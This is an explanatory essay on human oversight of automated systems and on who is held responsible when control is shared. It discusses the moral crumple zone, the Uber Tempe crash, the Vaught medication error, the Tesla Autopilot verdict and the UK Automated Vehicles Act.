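In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore leave the system's errors in place while making it look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who had the final say. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before it can get approval through a process open to the public.

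The Polish case fits Green's argument well. Because clerks had the final say, the ministry could present the tool as advisory, and the correction that mattered came from a court. Green objects to treating the power to override as a reason to approve the system. His position does not imply that clerks should lose that power, since a clerk who corrects one profile in 100 still helps the person profiled.

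Researchers working on meaningful human control, a concept that began in the debate on autonomous weapons, accept that a nominal overseer is not enough and try to specify what is needed. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, start from two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand what it can do, what effects it might have, and their own moral responsibility for those effects. They use these conditions to derive four properties, which the table applies to the two cases.

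| Property | Polish job centres | naviHealth, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| The system works within explicit moral limits | The law spoke of people's needs, but the formula aimed at set proportions | The target made no allowance for differences in patients' health |
| People and software represent the situation in compatible ways | No option for homelessness | Staff saw patients who still needed care, but the target counted days |
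| Responsibility matches ability and authority | Clerks had the final say and about five minutes | Staff could object, but risked dismissal |
| The software's actions link to people aware of their responsibility | The ministry kept the formula secret | In dispute |

One well-informed designer could satisfy the tracing condition while the clerk understands nothing, so the condition may seem too easy to meet. The third property addresses this by reducing the clerk's responsibility to match. Responsibility then shifts towards the ministry that wrote the formula or the managers who set the target, which also answers much of Green's worry about blame.

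Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) add in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* that effective control is not always meaningful, giving the example of a drug dealer who controls his attack dog very well. The 1% target also seems to have been effective control, but over the staff.

The four properties came out of structured discussion among researchers, and nobody can tell from the list alone whether a particular office meets them. Green's demand for evidence before adoption would fill that gap, so the two approaches are more compatible than they first appear. An agency could, for example, run the system in a few offices, plant known errors among the results, and publish how many the staff caught while handling the planned caseload.

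Such a test would have to cover cases that never reach a person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hypothetical employer whose software scores video interviews and lists the candidates who pass. The employer can reject anyone on the list, but has no occasion to reconsider the people the software left off.

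## Who is held responsible when authority was shared?

Green worried that human oversight lets an agency blame whoever had the final say. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone."

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, summarises the idea, a person can similarly bear the brunt of moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, which "protects the integrity of the technological system". This can be accidental or intentional. The double bind describes an operator's position before and during an event, while the moral crumple zone describes who is blamed afterwards.

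Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447. In both, official bodies later looked beyond the operators, although the French appeal ruling against Air France and Airbus came 17 years after the crash. The first account of an accident may therefore blame the operator without settling who was responsible.

The idea also combines two claims, that the person had little control and that they took most of the blame. In some cases only the second is true.

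### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to develop self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was supervising from the driver's seat and could take control at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. Volvo's own emergency braking, Uber's software and Vasquez could each have prevented the death or made it less likely.

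According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo's braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, a British test centre found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

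Uber's software detected Herzberg in time but did not recognise the danger.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | 45 mph | Software switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and discards her earlier positions at each change |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Software plans to steer round an unknown object |
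| 1.2 | 43 mph | Software predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay before braking because it feared that false alarms would cause the car to brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

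A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Because Uber wanted to avoid unneeded braking, the car had very little automatic protection against a hazard that the software recognised late.

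Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. A television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. Her final glance lasted five seconds and ended one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash. Vasquez had the authority to intervene and, by that estimate, would have been able to if she had been watching.

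But Uber had made it harder for Vasquez to keep watching. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Boeing had similarly relied on pilots to correct a rare failure of the 737 MAX within seconds.

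### Driver and company after Tempe

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The legal consequences were divided much less evenly. Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her one-page letter did not explain why. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

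Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone and Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

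The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea in who was punished, but not in how much control Vasquez had. She could have prevented the death by doing her job. However, Uber had decided to rely on a lone, poorly supervised operator as the last safeguard, and no individual at the company faced a criminal penalty for that decision.

### A medicine cabinet that nurses overrode every day

On 26 December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The nurse RaDonda Vaught typed "VE" into an automated medicine cabinet, but Versed did not appear because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught used the cabinet's override, searched again and took out the wrong drug, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. Murphey died the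 next day.

Vaught later told Tennessee's nursing board that nurses overrode the cabinets every day, partly because a new records system was causing delays. By her account, Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. If overrides were that routine, this one is weak evidence of carelessness. Her later mistakes were more serious. She gave Murphey vecuronium even though it comes as a powder, while Versed is a liquid, and the vial's cap warned about paralysis. She then did not stay to monitor her.

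In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital had dismissed her and settled with the family. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital, though a state investigator testified that it bore a heavy burden of responsibility.

As in Tempe, the person had real control over the final act, and the organisation set the conditions. Vaught could have read the label, but only the hospital could decide which drugs the override released or require a second nurse to confirm a paralysing drug.

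### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, whereas a criminal court decides only whether the defendant is guilty. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided fault between the driver and Tesla for a crash involving Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Model S went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent to look for a dropped phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. As in the Paris taxi crash, the driver did not understand what was about to happen when he made an input that counted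 as an override.

McGee admitted he was at fault for being distracted and settled separately. The jury still put 33% of the blame on Tesla in August 2025. The plaintiffs had argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers, and Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. If the first two sums are Tesla's 33% share, the total compensatory damages were about $129 million. Tesla would then pay almost twice that total for a third of the fault, because it alone owes the punitive damages.

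In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states asked the court to cancel the award or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

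The parties disagree about whether McGee's recklessness should excuse Tesla. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, Tesla helped cause the inattention it blames. In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

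### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the Miami jury was not unusual in putting most of the blame on the driver. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame in hypothetical cases where a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. When only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient on faulty automation, and that legislation might regulate it better.

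In the study mentioned earlier of crashes that drivers could not reasonably have avoided, participants recognised that the automation had reduced the driver's ability to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver most. Telling jurors that supervision is difficult may therefore not be enough to change how they assign blame.

Both studies used descriptions of crashes, but jurors at a trial get far more evidence. The Miami jury heard the case against Tesla's design in detail, which may explain why it assigned the company a third of the fault despite the driver's admission.

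### Do drivers feel responsible?

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked drivers themselves. In a simulator with a virtual reality headset, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road, controlling only the steering while the speed stayed fixed at 50 km/h. In one mode, the driver and the software pushed on the wheel together. In the other, the software steered alone until the driver applied enough force to take over, and resumed steering once the driver had let go for more than a second. On every automated drive, the software silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision.

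Drivers reported feeling highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference between them. Some drivers said they felt less responsible when the shared wheel forced them into a manoeuvre, or when their hands were off the wheel while the software steered alone. Neither the number of interventions nor the distance between the car's path and the software's planned path predicted how responsible drivers felt.

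The researchers told participants that they must intervene if the car behaved unsafely. The researchers suggest that this instruction was enough to make drivers accept responsibility, even where the system might have left them unable to fulfil it. A driver's admission of responsibility after a crash is therefore weak evidence that the driver had effective control.

Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report feeling more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The results are preliminary because the participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university community. George and colleagues present them mainly as a trial of their method.

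### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must answer for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is not criminally liable for offences such as dangerous driving or speeding that arise from the way the car drives itself.

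Even with this protection, the user-in-charge must be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car asks them to take over, the protection lasts only until a set transition period ends. After that, they are liable as an ordinary driver, whether or not they have taken the wheel. In aviation, by contrast, the pilot in command remains directly responsible for the aircraft while the autopilot is flying.

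The Act does not help people whose job is to supervise, although the double bind is worst for them. It draws a clear line between driving and not driving, and supervisors count as drivers. Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have qualified, because both were supposed to be watching the road. The Act does restrict marketing that could make people think a driver assistance system is self-driving, which addresses the complaint about the name "Autopilot".

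The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it. A case would be difficult if the user started to take over during the transition period and steered into another car. The court would have to decide whether the car's driving or the user's caused the crash.

### Does less liability mean less vigilance?

The main objection to shielding drivers from punishment is that they would have less reason to pay attention. This is plausible for cars that need supervision. If telling drivers they are responsible makes them feel responsible, telling them they are not could make them feel less responsible.

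Liability may be a weak incentive for an individual supervisor to stay attentive. Suppose an hour of distraction leads to a serious crash once in 50,000 hours, and the crash costs the driver the equivalent of $500,000 in damages and punishment. An hour of distraction then costs $10 on average. If better software makes such crashes ten times rarer, the average falls to $1. The driver also rarely experiences the consequences, because most distracted drives end safely.

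A manufacturer sees the same risk differently. If its customers spend 100 million distracted hours a year in these cars, it can expect 2,000 such crashes, or 200 with the better software. It will notice them, and it can change the design. These figures are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on them. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argued similarly in the Tesla appeal that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A very large award could indeed persuade a company to withdraw a feature that prevents more crashes than it causes.

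Uber's records give some evidence that penalties alone do not keep supervisors attentive. The company could dismiss operators for using a phone while operating a test car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still identified 18 operators who had broken this rule, though it checked infrequently and usually after a report. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Vasquez was not among the 18, and nobody appears to have reviewed her videos before the crash.

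Punishment can also discourage people from reporting mistakes, and the American Nurses Association warned after Vaught's conviction that criminal charges for medical errors could do this. Vaught had reported her own error promptly. A hospital can't fix an unsafe override if nurses hide what happened when they used it.

Neither the Tempe records nor the simulator study compared different legal rules, so they don't show that drivers would be equally careful without liability. But there are more direct ways than liability to keep operators attentive. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.
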